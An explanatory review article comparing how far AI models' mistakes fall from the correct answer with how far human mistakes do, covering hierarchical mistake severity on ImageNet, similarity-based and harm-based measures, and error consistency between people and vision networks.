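# Are AI models' mistakes farther from the intended answer than human mistakes?

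## What it means for an error to be far from the target

Researchers in computer science and psychology compare the mistakes of AI models and people. They want to know whether a model that matches a person's score also works like a person, and whether safeguards developed for human error will catch a model's errors. They usually compare the number of mistakes, which doesn't show whether a model's wrong answers tend to be near misses or things no person would say.

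Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that AI errors differ from human ones in "their weirdness", rather than in their frequency or severity. They write that people tend to err at the edges of what they know. Human errors cluster (someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get the next one wrong), vary with fatigue, and often come with an admission of ignorance. By their account, large language models err at seemingly random points, and just as confidently as when they are right, so a model might be as likely to make a calculus mistake as to claim that cabbages eat goats.

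Calling AI mistakes weird is only partly a claim about their distance from the right answer. It is mostly about where the errors fall and how sure the model sounds. If a model solves a hard integral and then gives 13 for 7 + 5, the error is weird because nobody expects a mistake there, but the answer is off by only one. A clerk who misplaces a decimal point by one place makes a familiar error, but the figure is off by a factor of ten.

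How weird the errors are also varies from task to task. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that some of the weirdness is humanlike, since rewording a question changes people's answers in opinion polls as well as a model's answers. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017) describes an informal game at a 2017 speech-processing conference, in which visitors tried to tell a person's flawed transcript of a conversation from a machine's. They picked out the human one in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, barely better than chance. Errors that look random may also follow a pattern. On a test that asks for a person's mental state from a photograph of the eyes, *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) found that the model's wrong answers were far more consistent from run to run than people's.

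### Four questions about an error

It helps to distinguish how often a system errs, which items it gets wrong, which wrong answers it gives, and how far those answers are from the target. The target is the correct answer or the behaviour somebody intended.

Suppose two image classifiers label the same ten photographs, and both get the same three wrong. One of those three shows a husky. One classifier labels it a malamute, a similar sled dog, and the other labels it a toaster. Both classifiers have 70% accuracy. They also have perfect error consistency, which measures how much two observers agree on which items they get right or wrong, beyond the agreement their accuracies would produce by chance. Neither measure shows that "toaster" is farther from the correct answer than "malamute".

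*Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which one system mistakes bears for cats and another mistakes them for books. It proposes measuring misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, again corrected for chance. The paper compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option may well share a misunderstanding. Misclassification agreement can distinguish the malamute answer from the toaster answer, but it can't show which is worse, because a classifier that called the husky a wolf would disagree with the malamute answer exactly as much as one that called it a toaster.

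Different wrong answers can also be equally far from the target. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *H-ARC* (2024) compared people's wrong grids with those of two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The models' errors were about as far from the correct grids as people's were but substantially different in kind, so a comparison of distance alone would have made the models look humanlike.

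### Yardsticks, and why they disagree

Any claim about how far an error is from the target needs to state how distance is measured. Image researchers can use a category tree, in which "husky" and "malamute" fall under "dog" and "toaster" falls under "appliance". They define mistake severity as the height of the lowest category that contains both the true label and the wrong one, so mistaking a husky for a malamute is less severe than mistaking it for a toaster. For a puzzle with a hidden rule, one can write the rule the solver seems to have used as a short program and count the edits needed to correct it. Judges can also rate how serious a mistake is. For free text, software can turn each sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and score two sentences as similar in meaning when their embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

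Each measure of distance uses some features of an answer and ignores the rest, so two measures can rank the same two errors in opposite orders. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five review every apparent mistake that a strong image model made on a large part of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The panel's judgements mostly agreed with distance in the category tree. When the model's label and the correct label shared an immediate parent category, the panel called 80.9% of the mistakes fine-grained confusions between similar things, compared with 54.3% when the labels were three steps apart. But the panel also classed a confusion between goblet and vase as fine-grained, although they are four steps apart in the tree.

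Edit counts are also an imperfect measure of distance, because the result depends on what is edited. *H-ARC* counts differences between finished grids, and notes that an almost correct rule can still produce a grid very different from the right one. Counting edits to the rule instead would place the same error close to the target.

Similarity of meaning is the least reliable of the four measures. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compared a sentence saying that extra funding may be available with one saying that it may very well be available. They scored 0.96 for similarity, where 1 is the maximum, while one of the sentences and its negation scored 0.98. By this measure, a true statement can be closer to its opposite than to a harmless rewording. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the fault to a notion of similarity based mainly on topic, which a sentence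 and its negation share.

Philosophers of science have looked for a way to measure how far a false theory is from the truth since the 1960s, when Karl Popper wanted to say that science can progress from one false theory to another that is closer to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) begins with an easy case. There are eight planets, so "nine" is closer to the truth than "nine billion". Popper's own definition can't give this result, because it implies that no false theory is closer to the truth than any other, as Pavel Tichý and David Miller proved in 1974.

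Miller also objected to the natural fix, which is to count the features that a description gets wrong, because the count depends on the words used to describe them. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, a forecast of cold, rainy and windy makes one error, and a forecast of cold, dry and still makes three. But the same weather can be described with two new words, "Minnesotan" for weather that is either hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" for weather that is either hot and windy or neither. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The first forecast becomes cold, not Minnesotan and not Arizonan, which makes three errors, and the second becomes cold, Minnesotan and Arizonan, which makes only one.

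| Forecast | Errors in hot, rainy, windy | Errors in hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | 1 |

Calling the new words artificial compounds doesn't solve the problem, since one can define "rainy" from "hot" and "Minnesotan" in just the same way. One could still reply that some features really are more basic than others and that distance should follow those, or that the two vocabularies don't describe the same possibilities at all. In studies of AI errors, a category tree or a programming language is a choice of vocabulary, and a finding about distance holds relative to that choice until somebody repeats it with another.

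### Distance is not harm

*Reducing number entry errors* (Thimbleby and Cairns, 2010) quotes an American incident report about an infusion pump that ran at 68 millilitres an hour when the order was for 6.8. The patient died the next day. The two settings differ only by a decimal point, and any score that tracks topic would rate a sentence containing one as nearly the same in meaning as a sentence containing the other. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* cites a British review of 81 medication-error incidents between 1993 and 2000, with at least 29 deaths. The most common type of error was an incorrect dose.

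Thimbleby and Cairns define a numerical error as "out by *r*" when either *i*/*a* or *a*/*i* is at least *r*, where *i* is the intended number and *a* is the number the device acts on. They say that whether harm follows is "another matter", since being out by 2 with an intravenous chemotherapy drug would probably be far more serious than being out by 10 when counting vitamin C pills. Similarly, a mistaken "toaster" label does no damage in a holiday album.

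An answer can match the target in everything it includes and still be a serious error because of what it leaves out. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested AI advice on medical consultations and found that most of the potentially severe errors left out something the patient needed.

An error's distance from the intended text can be a misleading measure of its harm, as automatic scores for medical text show. *ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) altered radiology reports so that each contained either a clinically significant error or a harmless one. BERTScore, a widely used similarity score, gave the reports with significant errors an average of 97.3 out of 100 and those with harmless errors 93.0. Part of this reversal comes from the study's design, which left more unchanged text around the significant errors. Even so, a score that tracked clinical meaning would not have rated a report with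 the wrong tumour size so highly.

Human ratings avoid this problem, but "severity" can mean either distance from the target or harm. The ImageNet panel judged distance, calling a mistake major when a person who knows the categories would find it obviously wrong. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) asked clinicians whether a transcription error would change their understanding of the patient's condition and how much that mattered clinically, which is much closer to harm. Experts also disagree with each other. Two clinicians gave the same rating to 79% of 298 utterances, which is 0.54 on a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (full agreement). Most of their disagreements were over whether an error had no impact or a minimal one.

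### Comparing models with people

Comparing how far errors fall from the target requires an agreed target, which even ImageNet often lacks. When Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel review one model's 676 apparent mistakes, 298 of them (44%) turned out to be correct, unclear, or the fault of the original label. In one case, the model answered "bagel" for a picture of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough". Of the 378 real mistakes, the panel rated about 40% as major. On a subset of 1,000 images, the same model was slightly more accurate than the best human labeller, at 97.8% against 97.4%. A system can therefore err slightly less often than an expert and still make errors that, in the panel's view, most people would not. But the panel did not sort the human labeller's mistakes by severity, so the 40% figure is not enough to show that model errors lie farther from the target than human ones.

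People and models must also face the same task. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) asks that people get the same instructions, response format and tools as the model. Past comparisons have disadvantaged both models and people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may receive practice trials while models get none, so a model can perform poorly despite having the ability being tested. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found that one language benchmark took its human scores from workers paid only $3.60 an hour.

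Poor motivation increases the number of human errors and also changes how far they are from the target. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), a set of grid puzzles derived from ARC, people's mistakes included near misses, where the person had plainly grasped the idea, and blank grids from people who had given up. A blank grid can be very far from the target, but it is weak evidence of how people reason, and averaging it with the near misses will make people look stranger than they are.

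Comparing errors on images under equal conditions requires images of equal difficulty, which using the same blur setting does not guarantee. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore grade distorted images by how much each distortion lowers human accuracy. They also require a human ceiling, the level of agreement between people on the same images, because a model cannot match a human pattern of errors if people don't share one.

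### Scale and capability

Whether model errors move closer to the target as models improve depends on whether "improve" means an increase in scale or in capability. Scale refers to a model's number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the amount of training data, the computation used in training, or the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Capability refers to the model's accuracy or rank on a general benchmark.

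A language model's size and capability often increase together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the pattern behind this, in which more parameters, data and computation, in the right proportions, make a model steadily better at predicting the next word. But a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one. *How Small Can 6G Reason?* (2026) recounts that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same amount of training computation. More recently, Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

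A trend across a mixed set of models therefore provides little evidence about the effect of size. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of small models that repeat a failed action, bases its claim about scale on comparisons within one model family, where the training data stay roughly fixed. Across families, models of similar size differed widely. Wording can also obscure the effect of size. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) refers both to scaling "model intelligence" and to increasing model size, which are different experiments.

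The average distance of a model's errors can rise as the model improves, because the average covers only the errors that remain. Suppose a model makes nine errors at distance 1 and one at distance 8, for an average of 1.7. If its successor fixes eight of the near misses and changes nothing else, the average rises to 4.5, although no answer has moved farther from its target and the total distance has fallen from 17 to 9. If the successor fixed the far errors first, the average would fall. The ImageNet review showed neither pattern clearly. A more accurate model made 249 mistakes instead of 378, and the share of major ones fell from 40.7% to 35.7%, a difference small enough to be chance.

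## Distance measured on a hierarchy of image categories

Error distance is easiest to measure in image classification, because the categories are already arranged in a tree. The labels for ImageNet photographs come from WordNet, a database in which specialists linked each noun to the more general nouns above it, up to "entity". The lowest category that contains both the true label and the wrong one is their lowest common ancestor. The severity of the mistake is the height of that category, meaning the number of steps from it down to the farthest class beneath it.

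In a tree with six classes, ostrich and crane might fall under "bird", lion and zebra under "mammal", and car and bus under "vehicle". "Bird" and "mammal" fall under "animal", and "animal" and "vehicle" fall under "thing". A network that calls an ostrich a crane makes a mistake of severity 1, because the lowest category they share, "bird", is one step above the classes. Calling it a lion has severity 2, and calling it a bus has severity 3. These steps are larger than they look because, in a tree that splits in two at every level, each extra step doubles the number of classes under the shared category.

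### Fewer mistakes, but not milder ones

In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) applied this measure to well-known ImageNet networks from the preceding years. Top-1 error, the share of images on which a network's first choice differs from the label, had fallen greatly, but the distribution of severity among the remaining mistakes had hardly changed. Mistakes were "equally likely to be absurd or catastrophic when they do occur".

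Severe mistakes became rarer as the networks made fewer mistakes overall, but their share of all mistakes stayed the same. The finding covers classifiers from before 2020 and includes no human errors for comparison.

Researchers had mostly stopped measuring severity by then. The organisers of the ImageNet competition used a hierarchical score in its early years, but dropped it after finding that it ranked the entrants in the same order as plain error. They had averaged severity over all images, counting a correct answer as zero, so the score depended mostly on the number of mistakes. Bertinetto and colleagues averaged over the mistakes alone. Multiplying their average by the error rate gives the average over all images. For example, a network that errs on 31.58% of images, with a mean severity of 6.97 per mistake, has a mean of 2.20 per image.

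### Training for milder mistakes

Standard training uses a penalty called cross-entropy, which treats all wrong classes alike. Bertinetto and colleagues tried two changes. One, hierarchical cross-entropy, splits the probability of a class into a chain, so that the probability of "husky" is the probability of "animal", times that of "dog" given "animal", times that of "husky" given "dog". Each link gets a weight of e<sup>−αh</sup>, where *h* is its depth in the tree. A larger α increases the penalty for mistakes near the top of the tree relative to those near the bottom.

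Soft labels change the training target. In standard training, the label for a picture of a husky is 100% husky. A soft label might be mostly husky, slightly malamute and very slightly toaster, with each category's share falling exponentially with its distance from husky in the tree. A setting called β controls how fast the shares fall, and a low β spreads the label widely.

The results below come from a 608-class portion of ImageNet, arranged in a tree of height 13, and from iNaturalist, which has 1,010 classes of organisms in an eight-level biological taxonomy.

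| Images | Training | Top-1 error | Mean severity per mistake | Mean severity per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet portion | Standard | 31.6% | 6.97 | 2.20 |
| ImageNet portion | Hierarchical, α = 0.5 | 37.2% | 6.58 | 2.45 |
| ImageNet portion | Soft labels, β = 5 | 37.3% | 6.62 | 2.47 |
| iNaturalist | Standard | 44.0% | 2.43 | 1.07 |
| iNaturalist | Hierarchical, α = 0.1 | 44.0% | 2.33 | 1.03 |
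| iNaturalist | Soft labels, β = 10 | 55.5% | 2.10 | 1.16 |

The strong settings lowered the average severity of mistakes, but the networks made many more of them. Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, objected that this is often no improvement. Adding mistakes that are milder than the average lowers the average, even if every severe mistake remains. For example, if a network makes ten mistakes with a mean severity of 6 and then ten more of severity 1, the mean drops to 3.5. When Karthik and colleagues counted mistakes at each height, they found that the hierarchical methods mostly added mild ones and left the number of severe ones about the same.

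The table shows the same effect. Per 1,000 images from the ImageNet portion, standard training gave about 316 mistakes with a total severity of about 2,200, while hierarchical training with α = 0.5 gave about 372 mistakes with a total of about 2,450. The net increase of about 56 mistakes added an average of about 4.4 each, which was low enough to reduce the mean severity per mistake even though total severity rose. The objection does not apply to the gentle setting on iNaturalist, which lowered both averages at the same error rate, but by only about 4%.

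Karthik and colleagues left training unchanged and instead had the network pick the answer with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose it gives "rose" a probability of 0.40, "bus" 0.35 and "car" 0.25, and that the penalty is 1 for confusing the two vehicles and 2 for confusing a vehicle with a flower. Answering "rose" has an expected penalty of 0.60 × 2 = 1.20. Answering "bus" has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.05, so the method picks "bus" even though "rose" is the most likely. They proved that the method never changes the first choice when that choice has a probability above one half, which is common because networks are overconfident. Its main benefit is therefore a better ranking of the other answers.

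Making mistakes less severe need not reduce accuracy, however. In *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, Garg, Sani and Anand (2022) trained a classifier for every level of the category tree, using shared features, and reported milder mistakes with no rise in top-1 error.

### Larger models and different training

Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, measured the severity of mistakes on ImageNet for 75 models. Of these, 36 were trained on class labels alone and 39, including OpenAI's CLIP models, on images paired with text. Their measure equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes under the common ancestor, rather than the ancestor's height. A score of 6.64 corresponds to an ancestor that covers about 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

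| Model | Top-1 accuracy | Mean severity per mistake | Classes under an ancestor at that severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 6.64 | about 100 |
| ResNet-50 (larger) | 73.3% | 6.54 | about 93 |
| CLIP RN50 | 57.9% | 6.33 | about 80 |
| CLIP RN50x4 (larger) | 64.1% | 6.17 | about 72 |

In both families, the model with more parameters made fewer mistakes, and its mistakes were slightly closer to the intended answer. The type of training affected severity more than size did, since even the smaller CLIP model made milder mistakes than the larger ResNet. But that CLIP model also made far more mistakes than the ResNet, so Karthik's objection could apply here too.

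But the low severity was more than an effect of averaging, because it predicted how well models handled out-of-distribution images, which differ from those they were trained on. Across the 75 models, the correlation with accuracy on sketches had a strength of 0.90 for severity on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but only 0.28 for accuracy on those photographs. To explain this, Shi and colleagues suggest that a network that recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks will confuse them with cranes or flamingos, but can still recognise a drawing of one. If it relies on the grass in the background instead, it will confuse ostriches with lions and fail when the grass is missing.

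### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and reply in free text, and their replies can be vague without being wrong. In *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025) therefore place each reply in a taxonomy and compute two scores. Hierarchical precision is the share of the path from the root to the reply that is also on the path to the correct category. Hierarchical recall is the share of the path to the correct category that the reply's path covers.

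Suppose the true path is plant, tree, conifer, Norway spruce. The reply "conifer" has a path of three nodes, all of them correct, so its precision is 3/3 and its recall is 3/4. The reply "oak", with the path plant, tree, oak, has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 2/4. An answer with perfect precision and low recall is correct but unspecific. A wrong answer can still score high on both measures, as when naming a French château for a picture of Stirling Castle scores 0.83 on each.

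Ordinary text-similarity scores are a poor substitute for distance on the hierarchy. On pairs of names from iNaturalist, BERTScore had a correlation of 0.01 with hierarchical precision, and the best of the nine measures reached 0.35. The prompt also matters. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues found that larger commercial models were better than small public ones at making their answers more or less specific on request. A model can therefore avoid errors far from the intended answer by giving a general answer such as "a bird".

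The most recent measurement of mistake severity against model size comes from *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 open-weight models with 3.75 to 38.4 billion parameters. The models classified 100,000 images of organisms at ranks from phylum down to species. Their average accuracy fell from 72.5% for the phylum to 12.3% for the scientific name. When a model named the wrong species, the closest common ancestor of that species and the correct one was on average 3.5 to 4.4 ranks up, depending on the model. A typical mistake was therefore a species from another family or order.

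More parameters mostly helped with the broad categories. From its 8-billion to its 38-billion-parameter version, InternVL3's accuracy rose 18.7 percentage points at the rank of class but only 6.5 for the scientific name. This pattern should make far errors rarer. Qwen3-VL showed the opposite pattern between 8 and 32 billion parameters, as its accuracy fell from 68.0% to 61.5% at class and rose from 20.2% to 24.4% for the scientific name. Across all 18 models, higher accuracy was loosely associated with lower severity (rank correlation −0.66).

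Rayeed and colleagues warn against ranking models by severity alone. BioCLIP-2, a specialist model, had a severity of 1.00 at the phylum level, among the worst they measured, but a version of it got 98.5% of phyla right, so its severity was averaged over only the hardest images. Llama-3.2-Vision got 45% of phyla wrong but had a severity of only 0.16. The severity average also leaves out replies such as "a small brown bird", which don't name a point in the taxonomy and made up between 2.5% and 23.3% of answers, depending on the model. The study didn't test proprietary models or people.

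### Faulty labels and odd trees

Faulty labels are common in ImageNet, not only among the mistakes that the expert panel reviewed. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates from an expert review that close to 20% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation photographs that are pixel-for-pixel copies of training photographs but have different labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) gathered new label proposals from several models, and at least one model's proposal differed from the original label on 24,889 of the 50,000 validation images. Annotators in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found the best models' predictions almost indistinguishable, on average, from the official labels.

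Faulty labels can distort severity as well as accuracy. If a photograph shows a dog on a sofa and the label is "sofa", a network that correctly answers "dog" is scored as making a very distant mistake on the tree. As networks improve, they make fewer real mistakes but the faulty labels remain, so correct answers scored as mistakes can become a larger share of the total. This may partly explain why Bertinetto and colleagues, who scored networks against a single label per image, saw so little change in severity.

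WordNet's tree places some concepts oddly. Bertinetto and colleagues found bubbles, traffic signs and traffic lights under abstract concepts, and had to move them by hand. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025), Qin, Varghese and colleagues dropped some poorly placed concepts from a test, including "bubble", which WordNet treats as a kind of ball. More generally, in *Misalignment of Semantic Relation Knowledge between WordNet and Human Intuition* (2024), Cao and Teufel found that the number of steps between two words in WordNet is not a reliable guide to whether people see one as a kind of the other.

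Steps in the hierarchy also differ in size. *I Am Going MAD* (2020), which looks for images on which two classifiers disagree most, gives each link in WordNet its own weight. With these weights, two water birds are 0.0037 apart, while two constructions with unrelated functions are 0.0859 apart. In the researchers' informal tests, the weighted distances matched human judgement better than distances that counted every link equally.

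Researchers can also use people's judgments instead of the tree. *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (2020) scores a mistake by how inexplicable a person would find it. For a set of ten classes, it derives these scores from the labels people gave to individual images. This suits the comparison with human error better than WordNet does, but collecting such labels for 1,000 classes would take far more work.

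A mistake that is distant in WordNet may also have an understandable cause. In *Semantic Depth Matters*, Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025) compared the classes that networks confuse with the classes that they learn to represent similarly. They note that a network may treat two classes as similar when WordNet does not because the classes share an environment or only look alike.

Still, the results don't depend entirely on WordNet. Shi and colleagues built 75 alternative trees by grouping classes according to the image features of different models. With these trees, the correlation between severity and accuracy on sketches averaged 0.77, compared with 0.90 for WordNet. When Bertinetto and colleagues randomly shuffled their tree and trained networks on it, the networks' mistakes became much more severe. Evidently, networks tend to confuse classes that really are similar, and WordNet partly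 captures those similarities.

### Human mistakes on the same scale

Few studies directly compare how far human and network labels are from the correct ones. Most human data on ImageNet concern the number of errors. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that two trained annotators, who could give up to five guesses per test image, had estimated error rates of 5.1% and 12.0%. On the 258 images that the less accurate annotator labelled, the network GoogLeNet alone failed on 8, the annotator alone failed on 24, and both failed on 7. These figures are relevant to error consistency, but they don't measure distance.

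The expert panel of Vasudevan and colleagues comes closer, because it judged the severity of mistakes by how obvious they would be to a person. One major mistake was labelling a picture of dough "jigsaw puzzle". The panel also sorted its main model's real mistakes by type. It judged 64.0% to be confusions between similar things, and another 14.3% to be similar confusions involving an object that has no ImageNet class, such as a chinchilla labelled "hamster". In 13.8% of cases the model seemed to rely on misleading cues, as when it predicted a desktop computer in a scene with a desk, a mouse and a monitor but no computer. The remaining 7.9% involved unusual examples of a class.

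The more accurate model in that review made about 89 major mistakes, compared with about 154 for the less accurate one. To track such mistakes over time, the panel collected 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had made a major mistake. Most older networks, from AlexNet to the ResNets, got between 10 and 25 of them right, while CoCa, one of the best models of 2022, got 42. More capable models therefore made fewer errors that people would find absurd, though it is not clear that such errors were a smaller share of their mistakes.

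The best human labeller in a 2020 study by Shankar and colleagues was wrong on 4.6% of organisms and 1.0% of objects, while the panel's main model was wrong on 2.6% and 1.9%. The labeller's mistakes were more concentrated than the model's among animals and plants, where a wrong answer is often a neighbouring breed or species. This suggests that human errors are closer to the target on the tree, on average, though this is inferred from error rates rather than measured distances.

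Work on free descriptions has a similar gap. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) scored how similar models' descriptions of scenes were to people's. The average score was 0.71 for descriptions with no identified errors, 0.560 for those with a mistake about spatial relations, and 0.381 for those in which the model had invented something. Some model errors evidently move a description much farther from what people say than other model errors do, but the result does not show how far people's own errors would move it.

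The data for a direct comparison on ImageNet already exist. Vasudevan and colleagues re-scored the labels that people had given in the 2020 study, so a researcher could measure how far the wrong labels are from the correct ones on the WordNet tree and compare those distances with the networks'. But the best labeller made only about 26 mistakes on 1,000 images, so the estimate for any one person would be rough.

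## Whether humans and models fail on the same images

Measuring how far an error lies from the correct label requires only one observer, but most direct comparisons of people and vision models show both the same images and check whether they fail on the same ones. The idea predates modern neural networks; in 1964 the psychologist David Green argued that a theory of perception should predict a person's response to each stimulus, not only the average score.

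In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) applied this idea to neural networks and called it error consistency. They reasoned that two observers who use the same strategy should find the same images hard, so if their errors fall on unrelated images, their strategies must differ. Matching errors don't prove that the strategies match, though, because different methods can produce the same output, as the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort always do.

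### Correcting agreement for chance

Error consistency starts from the observed agreement, the share of images that two observers both get right or both get wrong. This share is hard to interpret alone because two accurate observers agree often even if their strategies differ. If each is right on 95% of images and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% of the images.

The agreement to expect by chance depends on the two accuracies, p₁ and p₂. If the errors are independent, both observers are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which gives

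chance = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance).

This is Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for comparing two raters, applied to "right" and "wrong" instead of to the labels. A κ of 1 means the observers always succeed and fail on the same images, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. A negative κ means one tends to succeed where the other fails.

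In one of the experiments that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, people and networks named objects from black silhouettes. People were right 75% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used network, was right 54% of the time. (The paper gives 54% as the average of all its networks, but the individual accuracies it lists average about 45%.) Chance agreement is then 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52. If the observed agreement were 0.60, a figure chosen only for illustration, κ would be (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.17.

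The table shows what this means for 200 silhouettes, of which the person gets 150 right and the network 108.

| | Independent errors | Illustrative case | Greatest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81 | 89 | 108 |
| Only the person right | 69 | 61 | 42 |
| Only the network right | 27 | 19 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 31 | 50 |
| Observed agreement | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| κ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.56 |

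κ is far below 1 even in the last column. The person gets 42 more images right than the network, so they must disagree on at least 42. In general, the observed agreement can't exceed 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, so κ can reach 1 only if the two observers are equally accurate. Here that limit is 0.79, which caps κ at about 0.56. The observed agreement also can't fall below |p₁ + p₂ − 1|, which is 0.29 here and keeps κ above about −0.48.

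### The 2020 comparison

Geirhos and colleagues took their human data from earlier experiments, in which people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. They compared these answers with those of sixteen convolutional networks, the standard type of vision model in the 2010s. The networks sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers averaged the probabilities of the classes within each of the 16 categories, such as the dog breeds within "dog".

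The experiments used four kinds of image. Cue-conflict images combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and the correct answer is the shape. Edge images look like line drawings, and silhouettes show only a filled outline. Ten people took part in each of these three experiments, which had 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 edge images and 160 silhouettes. The fourth kind was plain photographs, with data from two people. People and networks both got about 96% of the photographs right, so there were few errors to compare.

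The cue-conflict images gave these results:

| Pair | Accuracy of each | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 78% and 78%, on average | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 19% and 78% | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 18% and 78% | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 18% and 78% | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 18% and 18% | 0.711 |

The designers of CORnet-S modelled it on the primate visual system, and it had the best results to date on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well they match brain recordings and behaviour. But its κ with people was no higher than that of ResNet-50, and slightly lower than that of the 2012 network AlexNet. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 were both right or both wrong on roughly 91% of the images, compared with about 70% expected by chance.

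Networks also agreed with each other more than people did on the edge images and silhouettes. The highest κ of all, 0.793, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which have different designs and depths (121 and 18 layers).

Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not reliably make errors more like people's. Among the sixteen networks, κ with people was unrelated to ImageNet accuracy on cue-conflict and edge images. As ImageNet accuracy increased, κ rose on silhouettes but fell on plain photographs. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks were very likely using different strategies.

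These results are now out of date. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of heavily altered images, reports κ values of 0.15 to 0.45 between newer models and people.

### How unequal accuracy holds κ down

People got 78% of the cue-conflict images right and ResNet-50 got 18%, and these average accuracies cap their κ at about 0.12. The measured κ of 0.068 is close to zero, but it is more than half of that maximum. When ResNet-50 named the shape correctly, a typical person was also right about 90% of the time, compared with 78% over all the images. The accuracy gap was wider on the edge images, where people averaged 87% and the networks 23%. That caps κ at about 0.08, so even the greatest possible agreement would have looked close to chance.

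Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) made this objection in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* after reanalysing the edge images. They proved that if two accuracies differ by *d*, κ can be at most (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²). On the edge images, κ was low wherever the difference in accuracy was large. They concluded that the low agreement between people and networks came at least partly from this difference.

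The same problem affects a more encouraging result from 2020. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks trained to rely on shape. As the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture rose from 21.4% to 34.7% and then 81.4%, κ with people rose from 0.068 to 0.098 and 0.195. Relying on shape could make networks' errors more humanlike, but shape was also the correct answer, so these networks presumably got more images right, which would raise the cap on κ.

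Qian and colleagues also traced part of the high agreement between networks to the step that turned 1,000 classes into 16. Averaging the probabilities left the networks with strong biases towards some of the 16 categories, and observers who share a bias will fail on many of the same images. When they replaced the averaging with a classifier trained to predict the broad category from each network's internal activity, the networks became more accurate and κ between them fell substantially.

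Their own measure, decision variable correlation, avoids both problems by comparing how strongly observers lean towards one answer on each image. For a pair of categories such as cars and chairs, they find the direction in an observer's internal activity that best separates the two. Each image's position along that direction is its decision variable, and they correlate these positions between observers. Suppose two observers rank a set of images in exactly the same order, from most carlike to most chairlike, but one answers "chair" when in doubt. They will disagree about many images in the middle, which lowers κ, but their decision variables will still match.

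This measure needs recordings from inside the observer, so Qian and colleagues used the brain activity of two macaque monkeys that had viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. The correlation was about 0.57 between the two monkeys. It averaged 0.29 between a monkey and a network, across 43 networks. They also computed κ on the same data, using a trained classifier to read a decision from each brain or network.

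| Pair | κ on cue-conflict images, 2020 | κ on the monkey data, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, or two monkeys | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Network and person, or network and monkey | about 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Two networks | 0.71 (CORnet-S and ResNet-50) | 0.23 |

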